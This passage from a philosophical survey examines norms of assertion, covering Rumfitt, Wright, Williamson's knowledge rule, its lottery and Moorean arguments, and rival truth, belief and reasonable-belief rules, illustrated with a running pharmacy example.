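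An assurance is also addressed to somebody. If a passer-by overheard Cora and walked to the locked door too, he could warn people not to rely on her, but he could not complain to her, "You told me it was open." The man with the prescription could make that complaint, even if he had doubted her from the start.

Rumfitt then asks how a speaker manages to give one particular assurance and no other. In his example, he wants to tell his friend Kurt, who speaks only German, that dogs bark. He can rely on the general practice of taking speakers to vouch for the truth of the declarative sentences they address to a hearer, unless they are joking or being ironic. So he needs a sentence that Kurt will take to be true only if dogs bark.

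"Hunde bellen" meets this requirement, but so does "Hunde bellen und England wird die nächste Weltmeisterschaft gewinnen", which adds that England will win the next World Cup. If Rumfitt chose the longer sentence, Kurt would gather that dogs bark, but he could also complain if England lost. To avoid vouching for more than he means to, Rumfitt needs a sentence that Kurt will also take to be true if dogs bark, whether or not England wins. Together, the two requirements are that Kurt should take the sentence to be true if and only if dogs bark, so that Rumfitt vouches for the barking and nothing else.

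Kurt must be ready to reason from this fact as well as know it. Otherwise he might know that dogs bark if "Hunde bellen" is true, hear Rumfitt vouch for the sentence, and fail to conclude that dogs bark. Rumfitt relies on Kurt to be ready to infer that dogs bark if he learns that the sentence is true, and that the sentence is true if he learns that dogs bark. He also expects Kurt to infer that dogs don't bark if the sentence is false, and that the sentence is false if dogs don't bark. People make these inferences constantly. If a politician says that exports have recovered and a statistician whispers "That's false" to someone nearby, a listener who believes the statistician concludes that exports have not recovered.

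This is the kind of explanation Wright had asked for. A general practice makes uttering a sentence an assurance, and the sentence's truth condition determines what the assurance covers. But the explanation does not favour realists, because it does not require truth conditions that could hold when nobody is able to find out whether they do.

Rumfitt tells Kurt that dogs bark. He may seem to have revived the view that speakers assert their sentences to be true, since Kurt takes him to vouch first for the sentence and only then for what it says about dogs. But under the practice, uttering the sentence is enough to vouch for it. Rumfitt need not say anything about the sentence, so the regress never starts.

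His account also raises a problem for Dummett's suggestion that, in the most basic sense, a sentence is true just in case an assertion of it would be correct. The sentence "It is raining but no one is asserting that it is raining" is true on a wet night when everybody is asleep, but nobody could correctly assert it, because asserting it would make it false. People still understand the sentence and can suppose that it is true, so Rumfitt concludes that suppositions do not get their contents from the corresponding assertions. He holds that supposing and telling share a content because both use a sentence with a truth condition. Dummett could reply that he was describing only where the notion of truth begins, and that people understand this sentence through its parts, each of which they can assert in suitable circumstances. That reply would save his account of where the notion comes from, but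 his formula still can't be right for every sentence.

### Committing oneself without asserting

Peter Pagin has argued that people can't assert something just by announcing a commitment to its truth. If he is right, there is more to asserting than taking on a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who solemnly declares a commitment to its being true that black swans exist. The speaker has taken on the commitment and will have to answer for it, but does not seem to have asserted that there are black swans.

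Marsili broadly agrees, and supports the verdict by pointing out that the speaker could add "and there are no black swans" without contradicting themselves. The addition would be odd, but a person can be committed to something false. Someone who says "There are black swans, and there are no black swans" does contradict themselves.

Examples closer to ordinary speech are less clear. If Cora had said, "You have my word that the pharmacy is open," most people would say that she had told the man it was open. Marsili and Green (2021), in *Assertion: A (partly) social speech act*, argue that Pagin's method is unreliable because it produces too many counterexamples. But they accept that to assert something, a speaker must present it as true as well as commit to it.

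Marsili explains this further condition in terms of success. Presenting it as true that the pharmacy is open succeeds only if the pharmacy is open. Guessing also meets this condition, since "I'd guess it's open" was a wrong guess if the pharmacy was shut. An assertion differs from a guess in that the speaker cannot dismiss the question "How do you know?" On Marsili's definition, then, a speaker asserts that p by uttering words whose content is p, thereby presenting p as true and becoming committed to it. The assertion therefore succeeds only if p is true, and the speaker is answerable for p's truth.

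The philosopher John MacFarlane draws attention to what speakers can do after asserting something, particularly retracting it. To retract an assertion, in words that Ball quotes, is to render it "null and void". Ball argues that since Cora cannot undo having said "The pharmacy is open", retracting it must end something that her assertion left in force. Ball takes this to be her commitment. Retracting does not change the fact that she was committed from when she spoke until she retracted.

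The argument shows that asserting has a lasting result, but not that this result is responsibility for truth. People also withdraw offers and orders, and the speaker who declared a commitment about black swans could presumably withdraw it too, so retraction does not distinguish asserting from other acts that bind the speaker. Nor does it distinguish answering for truth from answering for grounds, since people retract groundless assertions as well as false ones.

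MacFarlane also separates rules about what a speaker may assert from the obligations that follow once they have asserted it. A dog's owner may have to pay for what the dog breaks without having done anything wrong by keeping it. Cora might likewise have to answer for saying something false even if she broke no rule by saying it. So the fact that speakers have to withdraw falsehoods does not by itself show that a rule forbids asserting them.

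### Truth and warrant

Wright argued in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that speakers are subject to a standard of truth, which is different from the standard of warrant. A sentence is warranted for someone who has good enough grounds for asserting it. Wright was arguing against deflationism, the view that there is nothing more to truth than the pattern "'The pharmacy is open' is true if and only if the pharmacy is open", with any other sentence in place of this one. Frank Ramsey gave an early version in 1927, when he wrote that to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is to say only that he was murdered. For deflationists, "true" is a convenience that lets people endorse what others have said without repeating it.

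Barton, in *Warrant and Objectivity* (2007), examines Wright's argument in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Speakers treat any reason to think a sentence warranted as a reason to assert it. They treat any reason to think it true in the same way.
2. By the deflationists' own pattern, "The pharmacy is open" is true if and only if the pharmacy is open, and "The pharmacy is not open" is true if and only if it is not.
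3. So if "The pharmacy is open" is not true, "The pharmacy is not open" is true.
4. Warrant does not work like this. Before he asks anybody, the man with the prescription has no warrant for saying that the pharmacy is open and none for saying that it is not.
5. So truth and warrant are different standards, and an assertion may meet one but not the other.
6. If "true" were only a device for endorsing assertions, warrant would be the only standard for them.
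7. So "true" is not only a device for endorsing assertions.

Some anti-realists would reject the second step. A constructivist who equates truth with having a proof cannot accept the pattern, because lacking a proof of a statement is not the same as having a proof of its negation. Dummett thinks the constructivist may still call this a notion of truth, as long as truth conditions determine what people assert. Deflationists cannot give up the pattern in this way, because it is their whole theory.

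According to Barton, the argument's weakness is its sixth step. A deflationist can admit that truth and warrant are different standards and say that they differ because warrant is a substantial property and truth is not. The existence of two standards does not show that each involves a substantial property. The deflationist can even treat "Assert only what is true" as a summary of rules that don't use the word "true": assert that the pharmacy is open only if the pharmacy is open, assert that oranges are citruses only if oranges are citruses, and so on for everything anyone might assert.

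This seems a good defence of deflationism, but it doesn't affect the fifth step, which is the one that matters for assertion. However one states the standard, Cora's assertion failed to meet it because the pharmacy was shut, and the notice on the door doesn't change that. The argument also doesn't require a realist's notion of truth. Wright offered anti-realists a standard he called superassertibility. Roughly, a sentence is superassertible if people could obtain a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further investigation. Cora's sentence had a warrant but was not superassertible, since anybody who tried the door would have found it locked.

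The American philosopher Richard Rorty objected that the distinction between truth and justification "makes no difference to my decisions about what to do". Price (2026) quotes the objection and replies that a norm of truth makes a huge difference to how people behave. Rorty is right about a single speaker deciding what to say. If someone had told Cora to say what was true, and not merely what she had good grounds for, she would still have had only her grounds to go on.

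The difference appears when there is more than one speaker. Suppose another passer-by has just seen the pharmacist lock up and go home ill, and tells the man that the pharmacy is shut. Both speakers have good grounds, so if good grounds were the only standard, both would have met it and they would have nothing to argue about. But they would assume that one of them must be wrong, and they would compare what they knew. Cora would then take back what she had said, although it had been reasonable to rely on the notice.

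## The knowledge rule, from 1996

Cora had to take back her answer because it was false. Ben's answer was true, so it meets a standard of truth, although he shouldn't have given it. Neither answer meets a standard of knowledge, because nobody can know that the pharmacy is open when it is shut, and someone who guesses correctly that it is open doesn't know it either. Of the speakers the man stopped in the street, only Ada meets this standard. Timothy Williamson defended it in *Knowing and asserting* (1996), and a revised version became a chapter of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

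### One rule for one act

Williamson supposes that assertion has rules, as a game does, and tries out the simplest possibility, which is that it has just one. The rule would have this form:

One must: assert p only if p has C.

Here "p" stands for whatever someone might assert, and "C" for a property still to be found. The rule forbids one combination, asserting p when p lacks C, and it never requires anybody to speak. If C is truth, this is the truth rule. Williamson's own candidate is the knowledge rule:

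One must: assert p only if one knows p.

He claims that the rule is constitutive, by which he means that it necessarily governs every assertion. He also claims that it individuates assertion, which means that no other act has this as its only rule. Bräuer illustrates both ideas with chess, whose rules make it possible to play chess and distinguish it from draughts. Ball points out in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion* that together these claims amount to a definition of assertion.

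Such a rule could not be a convention, because people can replace their conventions. If a community began to use declarative sentences under a laxer rule, Williamson would say they had taken up a different act, not changed the rule for asserting. But people can break the rule and still be asserting, just as someone who speaks ungrammatical English is still speaking English. The man can criticise Ben for breaking the rule because Ben has made an assertion. Williamson allows that breaches may be common, and requires only that speakers be somewhat sensitive to the difference between keeping the rule and breaking it.

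He uses the second claim to argue against the truth rule. A person can conjecture that the pharmacy is open, assert it or swear to it. All three acts go wrong in some way if the pharmacy is shut, but they require different amounts of evidence. A conjecture needs only to be more likely than not, while swearing to something requires unusual certainty. If "only if it is true" were the whole rule for one of these acts, it is hard to see why that act should be assertion rather than conjecture or swearing, whereas a rule about evidence can distinguish the three.

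Williamson offers this only as a reason for doubt. It does not count against someone who thinks that assertions must be true but does not expect that rule to distinguish asserting from everything else. Some supporters of the knowledge rule are equally cautious. Benton defends the rule in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* but leaves open whether it is constitutive.

### One ticket in a million

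A supporter of the truth rule can use a general principle to explain why speakers need grounds. If people must do something only when a certain condition holds, they should do it only when they have evidence that it holds. For example, people must not bury anyone who isn't dead, so they shouldn't bury anyone without evidence of death. Someone who does so is negligent even if the person buried was in fact dead. How much evidence people need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

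Williamson's main objection to this explanation concerns a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Someone who knows only the odds tells a ticket-holder flatly, "Your ticket did not win." The ticket did lose, but the ticket-holder may well feel some resentment on learning that the speaker was relying only on the odds, because the speaker lacked the authority they seemed to have.

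The truth rule has trouble explaining this. Suppose the result will come out in a few minutes and the ticket-holder hardly cares about it. The speaker then ran a one-in-a-million risk of briefly giving someone a false belief about something unimportant. People often run worse risks without being criticized. On Williamson's account, the ticket-holder's natural complaint is correct: "But you didn't know that my ticket hadn't won!"

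A rival explanation appeals to Grice's work on conversation. People do not usually tell others what they could easily work out for themselves, so the ticket-holder will assume that the speaker has inside information. The fault would then be that the speaker was misleading. Williamson replies with three variations:

- The speaker says, "Your ticket is almost certain not to have won." The ticket-holder could have worked this out too, but the remark is merely banal and unkind.
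- The ticket-holder doesn't know how many tickets the organisers sold, so the speaker really does have information that the ticket-holder lacks. The flat statement is still objectionable.
- The speaker says flatly that the ticket lost, but adds that they aren't claiming to have inside information. That doesn't help.

The first variation is less convincing than the others, because "almost certain" shows that the speaker is relying on the odds. In the other two, something besides a misleading suggestion does seem to be wrong. Grice's approach still has defenders. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that a truth rule, together with norms that govern all speech acts, explains the evidence better than a knowledge rule does.

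The speaker has equally good grounds for saying of each of the million tickets that it lost, and one of those statements would be false. But this also does not explain what is wrong with making just one of them. Williamson compares the case to an enormous pile of chocolates, one of which will make whoever eats it sick. It can be quite reasonable to eat one chocolate, even though there is an equally good reason to eat each of the others and it would be foolish to eat them all.

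The problem is not confined to statements about lotteries. In a second example, an expert knows whether something is so and hands out slips of paper after a draw. Applied to the pharmacy, it goes like this:

1. You have no idea whether the pharmacy is open, but the expert knows. You hold one of a million tickets.
2. If your ticket won, the expert writes the truth about the pharmacy on your slip. If it lost, the expert writes the opposite of the truth.
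3. Your slip reads "The pharmacy is not open." So the pharmacy is open if and only if your ticket lost, and the probability that it is open is 999,999 in a million.
4. If you were entitled to assert that the pharmacy is open, you would also be entitled to conclude that your ticket lost, and to assert that.
5. But you are not entitled to assert that your ticket lost, since you have only the odds to go on.
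6. So you are not entitled to assert that the pharmacy is open.

Williamson concludes that a probability short of certainty is never enough by itself to entitle anyone to assert anything. He argues that this still allows ordinary assertions like Ada's, even though her eyes could have deceived her, because she relied on seeing that the shop was open, not on a calculation of how reliable her eyes are. On his view, what people know is their evidence, so anything they know is certain relative to that evidence, though later discoveries may take the knowledge away.

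This answer protects Ada only if she has knowledge and the ticket speaker does not, and philosophers disagree about why the two would differ. The argument also depends on the reader judging the flat statement improper. Benton gives the argument little weight because some people, including some who accept the knowledge rule, do not share that judgement strongly. Graham (2023) agrees with him about this, although he opposes him in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*.

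### "How do you know?"

Williamson finds further evidence in how people respond to assertions. A hearer can nearly always ask "How do you know?", even when the speaker has not mentioned knowing anything. By contrast, "Where did you read that?" makes sense only if there is some reason to think that the speaker read it. A hearer who asks "How do you know?" is politely taking for granted that the speaker does know, but the question becomes a challenge if the speaker has no answer. "Do you know that?" is more aggressive, and "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still. We would expect these responses if a speaker who lacks knowledge has no right to make the assertion.

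Benton adds other patterns. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" are practically the same request. Someone who can't answer says "I don't know" to either one, though the first question was about the meeting, not anyone's knowledge. People who aren't sure weaken what they say, as in "Perhaps Amia went home early." It would be strange to add "Indeed, I know she did", because a person who knew would have had no reason to say "perhaps".

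But people who ask "How do you know?" may just want the speaker's reasons. Graham points out that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody then says, "Yes, I see that you have excellent reasons to believe it, but how do you know it?" If Cora had mentioned the notice on the door, the man would have been satisfied.

This explains the polite question well, but the blunter ones less well. If good reasons were all a speaker needed, Cora could answer "Do you know that?" with "No, but I was quite right to say it." Most speakers would insist that they do know, or retreat to a weaker claim such as "Well, it should be open, going by the notice." Anyone who thinks good reasons are enough has to explain why admitting "No, I don't know" sounds so much like backing down.

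### "It is open, but I don't know that it is"

The last of Williamson's three arguments concerns a version of the Moorean sentence with "know" in place of "believe". Suppose the man with the prescription says, "The pharmacy is open, but I don't know that it is." What he says could easily be true, as it was before he asked anybody. But it would be absurd to assert it. The knowledge rule explains why:

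1. By the rule, the man may assert the whole sentence only if he knows that the pharmacy is open and that he doesn't know it is open.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are so knows each of them. So he knows that the pharmacy is open.
3. He also knows that he doesn't know that the pharmacy is open.
4. People can know only what is true. So he doesn't know that the pharmacy is open.
5. Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other. So he cannot know what the whole sentence states, and he can never assert it without breaking the rule.

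Fitch's proof about truths that nobody knows uses the same reasoning. This reasoning also applies to Moore's original sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe it", on the usual assumption that people believe whatever they know.

The truth rule cannot explain the absurdity by itself, because the sentence can be true. A rule that requires only good evidence cannot explain it either. Someone who knows the odds in a lottery has excellent evidence that a certain ticket lost, and also that they don't know it lost. So they have excellent evidence for "Your ticket did not win, and I don't know that it didn't", but the sentence sounds just as absurd.

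Williamson considers whether the same argument would show that asserting requires certainty, since "The pharmacy is open, but I can't be certain that it is" also sounds odd. He replies that people tend to raise and lower their standards for knowledge and certainty together. When a speaker separates the two standards, as in "The pharmacy is open, but by Descartes's standards I cannot be absolutely certain that it is", the sentence no longer sounds odd. He seems right about the example, though some philosophers have preferred a rule that requires certainty.

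In *Three Problems for the Knowledge Rule of Assertion*, Tsohatzidis objects that the explanation ignores the word "I". Helen Wilson has amnesia and thinks she is somebody else. She can say "John is hiding and Helen Wilson doesn't know that he is hiding" without sounding odd, but she can't say "John is hiding and I don't know that he is hiding". Both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, so if the rule forbids the second, it should also forbid the first. Tsohatzidis also imagines Williamson among dangerous people who don't know who he is. Williamson might calmly tell them, "The Bodleian Library is closed and Timothy Williamson doesn't know that it is."

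Williamson's supporters can accept that the rule forbids all of these statements. If Helen knows that John is hiding, then what she says about Helen Wilson is false, but she has an excellent excuse because she doesn't know who she is. If the imagined Williamson knows that the library is closed, he is lying. Neither remark sounds odd, because Helen cannot see the fault in hers and the dangerous people cannot see the fault in his. The word "I" makes the fault plain to everyone. So the knowledge rule explains why nobody can properly assert such things, but explaining which of them sound absurd also requires facts about what people can see.

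Tsohatzidis also gives an example that sounds fine even with "I". A person might reason that gullible people are lied to without knowing it, admit to being gullible, and conclude, "People lie to me and I don't know that they do." This probably sounds fine because the speaker means that people sometimes tell them lies they don't recognise, which they can know without recognising any particular lie. If they meant that people lie to them and they have no idea that anyone ever does, the conclusion would be as absurd as the others.

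Another explanation applies the knowledge requirement to belief instead of assertion. According to Ball, Kent Bach holds that to assert something is to express a belief, that speakers should have the beliefs they express, and that people should believe only what they know. The man who says "It is open, but I don't know that it is" would then be expressing a belief and admitting that he ought not to have it. Frank Hindriks tried to derive a knowledge rule for assertion from similar premises. Ball objects that the derivation confuses two kinds of "must", since the duty to be sincere is moral and the duty to believe only what one knows is not. This is a good objection to the derivation, but Bach's view may still explain why the man's statement is absurd. A speaker who admits to either kind of fault in the belief they are expressing gives the hearer little reason to share it.

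### Seeming to know

The evidence from conversation and from Moorean sentences may show only that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that Moore already held a similar view, that a person who asserts something implies, but does not assert, that they know it. Williamson and Benton explain this by the knowledge rule, since people who do something that requires authority generally present themselves as having it. Someone who gives an order, for instance, presents themselves as entitled to give it.

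Graham replies that other explanations are possible, such as the one van Elswyk proposes in *Representing knowledge*. On this proposal, a plain declarative sentence contains an unpronounced "I know". Someone who says "Whales are mammals" has in effect said "Whales are mammals, I know", which is why saying the last two words aloud sounds redundant. The phrase works like "I believe" in "Inflation will fall, I believe", which guides the hearer without changing what the speaker is claiming about inflation. If van Elswyk is right, Moorean sentences sound contradictory because of what the words mean, and we don't need a special rule for asserting to explain them.

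The proposal has difficulty with assertions that people make without sentences. Green's witness told the police who the criminal was by writing "Mr. Pink" on a slip of paper. It would have been just as absurd to write "Mr. Pink, but I don't know that it was him", although there seems to be no declarative sentence that could contain an unspoken "I know". Van Elswyk could say that the slip abbreviates a sentence, but Green disputes this. Still, Graham is right that it takes a further argument to get from the claim that speakers present themselves as knowing to a rule that requires knowledge. The lottery case would provide that argument if everyone agreed about it.

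### Snow and foam

The most obvious objection to the knowledge rule is that it is too strict. Many people feel that Cora, who relied on the notice, did nothing wrong. In a similar example from Williamson, someone looks out on a winter's day, sees what appears to be snow, and says, "There is snow outside." In fact, a film crew has covered the ground with foam.

Williamson agrees that it is reasonable to say this, and thinks the knowledge rule can explain why. The person reasonably believes that they know there is snow outside. If knowing something entitles people to assert it, the person can also reasonably believe that they are entitled to say there is snow outside, so it is reasonable, other things being equal, for them to say it. But people can reasonably believe that they have permission when they don't. On this view, Cora, Ben and the person at the window all broke the rule, but only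 Ben did so without a good excuse.

A speaker can also have a good reason to break the rule knowingly, which is different from having an excuse. Suppose you are about to miss your train, and a stranger who thinks that the one on the next platform is probably yours shouts, "That is your train!" The stranger knows that they don't know this, but has no time to say "probably". Williamson holds that the stranger breaks the rule for a good reason, as a tourist in a hurry might knowingly speak bad grammar. He also thinks that people often care little about breaking the rule. In gossip or a lively seminar, they assert things unless they are sure that they don't know them, much as players in a friendly game overlook small fouls.

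DeRose's distinction between primary and secondary propriety, applied to Cora at the start, is another way of making Williamson's reply. Lee (2017) reports in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion* that Jennifer Lackey thinks the distinction is spurious, arguing that a speaker either breaks a norm and is open to criticism or does neither. Lee sympathises, but replies that "assertion" can mean the act of asserting or the thing asserted, and that either can be at fault. Cora was blameless in saying what she did, but what she said was false and she would take it back.

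Jonathan Kvanvig draws the same distinction and reaches the opposite conclusion. He says a speaker can take back only what they said, or take back the act of saying it. Cora would do the first and Ben ought to do the second. Kvanvig thinks norms of assertion concern only the act, so Cora broke none. Lee finds this puzzling, because it leaves Cora no reason to take anything back. But MacFarlane's example of the dog's owner suggests that speakers may have to correct the false things they have said even if they broke no rule by saying them.

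An alternative rule is that people must assert something only if they reasonably believe that they know it. Cora would have kept this rule. Williamson objects that it puts the fault in the wrong place, because there is something wrong with the statement that there is snow outside, and not only with the person's belief that they know it. He also thinks the rule would make permission too easy to get. Someone who knew that the pharmacy was shut could put a false notice on the door and so give the people it fooled a genuine right to assert that it was open. It seems more natural to say that the trick gives them only the appearance of a right. But anyone who thinks Cora was fully entitled to say what she did is unlikely to be persuaded, because they would say the same of the people who were tricked.

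The appeal to excuses shows that Cora's case does not refute the knowledge rule, but it does not favour that rule over the truth rule. Supporters of the truth rule can excuse Cora in the same way, and so could someone who thought that assertions required absolute certainty. Experiments can help settle whether ordinary speakers think that she broke a rule but had an excuse, or that she broke no rule.

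### Knowledge and what the speaker says

If the knowledge rule is right, the content of an assertion is not the whole condition for making it properly. Ada may assert "The pharmacy is open" only if she knows that it is open, but the sentence does not mean "I know that the pharmacy is open". If it did, its negation would mean "I don't know that the pharmacy is open", and "if the pharmacy is open" would mean "if I know that the pharmacy is open".

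If "The pharmacy is open" meant "I know that the pharmacy is open", then "The pharmacy is not open" would presumably mean "I don't know that the pharmacy is open". The man with the prescription had not yet asked anyone, so if he had said "The pharmacy is not open", his statement would have been true even while the pharmacist was serving Ada.

In "If the pharmacy is open, I'll buy plasters", the clause after "if" is about the pharmacy, not what the speaker knows, just as Dummett's New York conditional was not about the speaker's grounds. Benton gives an example in which the whole Moorean sentence comes after "if". A person can sensibly warn themselves that if it is raining and they don't know it, they will get soaked outside. If "It is raining" meant "I know that it is raining", they would be supposing that they both know and don't know it, and the warning would be useless.

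Putting knowledge into the content would also undermine Williamson's own evidence, which is that people can't properly assert "The pharmacy is open, but I don't know that it is" even though it may be true. The sentence would become a plain contradiction, like "I know it and I don't know it". Turri (2011) also observes in *The Express Knowledge Account of Assertion* that the sentence's content is consistent, so the inconsistency must come from somewhere else. On Turri's account, it comes from what speakers represent about themselves in asserting the sentence.

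A more basic problem is that the rule can't itself fix what people assert. It requires them to know what they assert, so something else, such as a truth condition, must fix the content first. Suppose the content of Ada's sentence were the condition under which the rule allows her to assert it. That condition is that she knows the content. The content would then be that she knows the content, which is circular and leaves out the pharmacy.

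"The pharmacy is open" and "I know that the pharmacy is open" differ slightly even when they stand alone. Under the knowledge rule, Ada may assert the second only if she knows that she knows the pharmacy is open. Williamson argues that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. In that case Ada could properly assert the first sentence but not the second, so they would differ in what Dummett called assertoric content as well as in ingredient sense. Philosophers who think that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it would say that the two sentences differ only inside longer ones.

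Van Elswyk comes closest to making knowledge part of a sentence's meaning, but he too keeps it out of the truth condition. He proposes that "Whales are mammals" contains a silent "I know", which affects only whether it is appropriate to say the sentence. The sentence is still true if whales are mammals, whatever the speaker knows.

Williamson points out that a rule requiring grounds can belong to two very different theories. Anti-realists of the kind Dummett described could start with the grounds that entitle people to assert a sentence and use them to explain its content, and then its truth. Williamson takes the content as settled and asks what relation a speaker must have to it. Speakers can't always tell whether they stand in that relation, as the foam example shows. He thinks theories of meaning based on assertibility conditions usually assume they can.

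Williamson illustrates this with mathematics, where the anti-realist's approach works best. Roughly, mathematicians may assert a theorem if and only if they have a proof of it. Williamson's explanation is that they normally know a theorem by having a proof. When someone has knowledge without a proof, or a proof without knowledge, the right to assert depends on the knowledge. A student who learns from a reliable lecturer that somebody has proved a theorem may assert it without having a proof. And if expert mathematicians wrongly persuade someone that there is a mistake in her own valid proof, she probably no longer knows the theorem and no longer has the right to assert it.

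In Williamson's view, people who assert something take responsibility for its truth, and they meet that responsibility by knowing that it is true. He compares this with obeying an order. If someone shouts "Don't move!" and you try to move but are paralysed, you have stayed still without obeying. Similarly, Ben said something true without having made sure of it.

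## Rival rules and doubts about rules, from 2002

Anyone who knows that the pharmacy is open believes it, is right and, on most accounts, has good grounds for the belief. Philosophers who find the knowledge rule too strict have mostly proposed rules that require only one of these. Others say the requirement varies from one conversation to another.

### The truth rule

Suppose the pharmacist, after twenty winters behind the counter, tells a new assistant, "Half the town will be in here with flu by Christmas." Then she notices a gap on a shelf and says, "The school's had lice again." She is relying on experience and would readily admit that she doesn't know either thing, but few people would say she should have kept quiet. Weiner uses predictions, like the first remark, and retrodictions, which are similar claims about the past, like the second. He concludes that people may assert what they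 don't know, provided it is true.

Such remarks count against the knowledge rule only if they are assertions. Gaszczyk, in *Norms of Speech Acts*, points out that Weiner uses "assertion" for almost anything people typically do with a declarative sentence, including predicting, arguing and reminding, while Williamson uses it more narrowly. Gaszczyk complains that philosophers often choose a rule first and then count whatever acts fit it as assertions. A less partisan test is how speakers respond to "How do you know?" The pharmacist can cheerfully answer, "I don't, but you wait," whereas Ada would be backing down if she said that about the pharmacy being open. So predicting and asserting seem to differ, which makes predictions weak evidence against a rule for asserting.

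Supporters of the truth rule can explain the demand for grounds, which Ben ignored, by saying that speakers need grounds if they want to obey the rule. Williamson's lottery speaker is harder for them to explain, because that speaker had excellent evidence. Weiner thinks this speaker misled the ticket-holder, because hearers expect a speaker to have the usual kind of grounds, and the usual grounds for saying that a ticket lost would be news of the draw.

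Whiting's *Stick to the Facts* (2013) accepts the truth rule but not this defence of it. Suppose the speaker has discovered that the organisers weighted the balls against this ticket. The speaker now has inside information, but still shouldn't say flatly that the ticket lost. Weiner treats "The pharmacy is open, but I don't know that it is" similarly, saying that the second half denies something the first half suggests. But people can usually repair a misleading remark by denying what it suggests. If a referee writes that Jones has nice handwriting, readers may gather that Jones is a poor philosopher, and the referee can correct this by adding that they didn't mean that. Adding "but I don't know that it is" to "The pharmacy is open" makes matters worse.

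Whiting's own defence distinguishes having permission to do something from acting on that permission. The fact that the pharmacy is open permits anyone to say so, but people can act in the light of a fact only if they know it. In one of Whiting's examples, Pip opens a cupboard because he has seen what looked like chocolate inside. What he saw was toy food, but there is real chocolate hidden at the back. Pip acts on his belief that there is chocolate in the cupboard, but not on the fact that there is. Similarly, the fact that the pharmacy was open permitted Ben to say so, but he was acting on a hunch rather than on that fact.

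On this account, a hearer who asks "How do you know?" is asking whether the speaker is acting on the relevant fact. The lottery speaker isn't. Someone who said "The pharmacy is open, but I don't know that it is" couldn't be either, because they would have to know both halves, which is impossible. Whiting can thus explain Williamson's evidence with a rule that doesn't mention knowledge. He also argues against the knowledge rule. If Ada's knowledge is what permits her to speak, she can act on that permission only if she knows that she knows, but asking her whether she does would be excessive.

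It remains unclear why acting without the relevant knowledge should be a fault. If people must never do something unless they can act on the fact that permits it, then they must not assert what they don't know, and the knowledge rule follows from the truth rule. Whiting notices this and denies that there is such a general requirement. But then Ben did only what he had permission to do, and it is hard to see what entitles the man to complain. Whiting would probably do better to accept the requirement and still say that truth is the basic standard.

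### The belief rule

Kent Bach's rule is that people must assert only what they believe. Ada, Ben, Cora and Dan obey it, and only Edith, who is lying, breaks it. Lying is a good place to start because nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with it. McKinnon, who denies that proper assertions have to be true, gives lying as a clear case of a faulty assertion. Speakers can also usually tell whether they are obeying Bach's rule, which they can't always do with a rule of truth.

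But speakers can go wrong without lying. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, quote Augustine's treatise on lying. Augustine writes that a person who says what they believe does not lie, but may still be at fault for believing what they shouldn't, or for thinking they know something they don't, even if that thing is true. Ben fits this description.

Bach can reply that Ben's fault lies in his belief, since people should believe only what they know. This doesn't quite fit the man's complaint, which is that Ben sent him somewhere on a hunch. If Ben had kept the hunch to himself, he would have believed the same thing, and the man would have had nothing to complain about.

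Other philosophers doubt that speakers always need to believe what they assert. Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, argues that speakers should help their hearers believe what they think the hearers have good reason to believe. This may differ from what the speakers themselves believe, since their hearers may be in a different situation.

### The reasonable-belief rule

The best-known speaker of this kind is Stella, a schoolteacher invented by Jennifer Lackey. Stella has held deep religious beliefs since childhood and does not believe in evolution. But she recognises that the evidence strongly supports it and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks Stella has asserted this and done nothing wrong, although Stella doesn't believe it and so, on the usual view, doesn't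 know it.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, proposes that people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and only if they would assert it partly because it is reasonable to believe. Stella obeys this rule because it would be reasonable for her to believe in evolution, whether or not she does. Cora obeys it too, and Lackey sees it as an advantage that the rule permits well-grounded assertions that turn out to be false.

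Defenders of the knowledge rule have several replies. One is that Stella isn't asserting anything in her own voice, but presenting what the school or the scientific community holds. That is plausible while she keeps to the lesson, but much less so if a pupil asks, "Is that really what happened?" and she says "Yes". Another reply is that she has good reason to break the rule, because her duty to her pupils matters more. A third is to relax the rule to require only that speakers be in a position to know what they assert. Stella has all the evidence she needs, and only her faith keeps her from knowing.

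Stella even lies by the standard definition, assuming she intends the children to believe her, since she thinks what she says is false. Many people will find it hard to accept that a conscientious teacher is lying. This may show that the definition is flawed, but it also suggests that the example is less straightforward than Lackey needs it to be.

In *From objections to KNA*, Ferreira Filho (2025) concludes instead from Stella's case that a rule for assertion should concern what hearers need, not what the speaker believes. Charlie Pelling had proposed such a rule, on which an assertion is proper only if it is fit to give a hearer knowledge. Stella obeys Pelling's rule because her pupils can learn about human evolution from her. Cora breaks it because nobody can come to know something false.

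Under Igor Douven's 2006 rule, which resembles Lackey's, people must assert only what is rationally credible to them. Whiting reports an objection by Jonathan Adler, illustrated here with figures. Suppose a colleague of the woman bound for New York or Chicago thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that she is in New York, a 50 per cent chance that she is in Chicago and a 5 per cent chance that she is somewhere else. He says, "She's in either New York or Chicago." Somebody replies, "She isn't in Chicago." The colleague doesn't take this as a challenge, and simply concludes that she is in New York. Yet the reply makes his original statement less credible, since the chance that it is true falls from 95 to 90 per cent (45 out of the remaining 50). If credibility were the standard, Adler argues, the colleague ought to feel challenged.

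Douven can answer that 90 per cent may still be enough. Suppose the colleague had instead given Chicago a 90 per cent chance, and New York and somewhere else 5 per cent each. The same news would leave him with even odds, and he would say, "Then I don't know where she is." His reaction seems to depend on how credible his statement is after the news, as one would expect if Douven were right.

Lotteries are a harder case for this kind of rule, because it is plainly reasonable to believe that a given ticket lost. Lackey and some others accept that people may sometimes say so. If a friend is sure of having won and is about to resign, it seems fine to say, "Don't be crazy: your ticket didn't win." Whiting replies that the friend could still fairly answer, "You don't know that!", and that the danger to the friend may justify breaking a rule. This explanation seems reasonable, though anyone who never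 found lottery statements improper doesn't need it.

### Standards that vary

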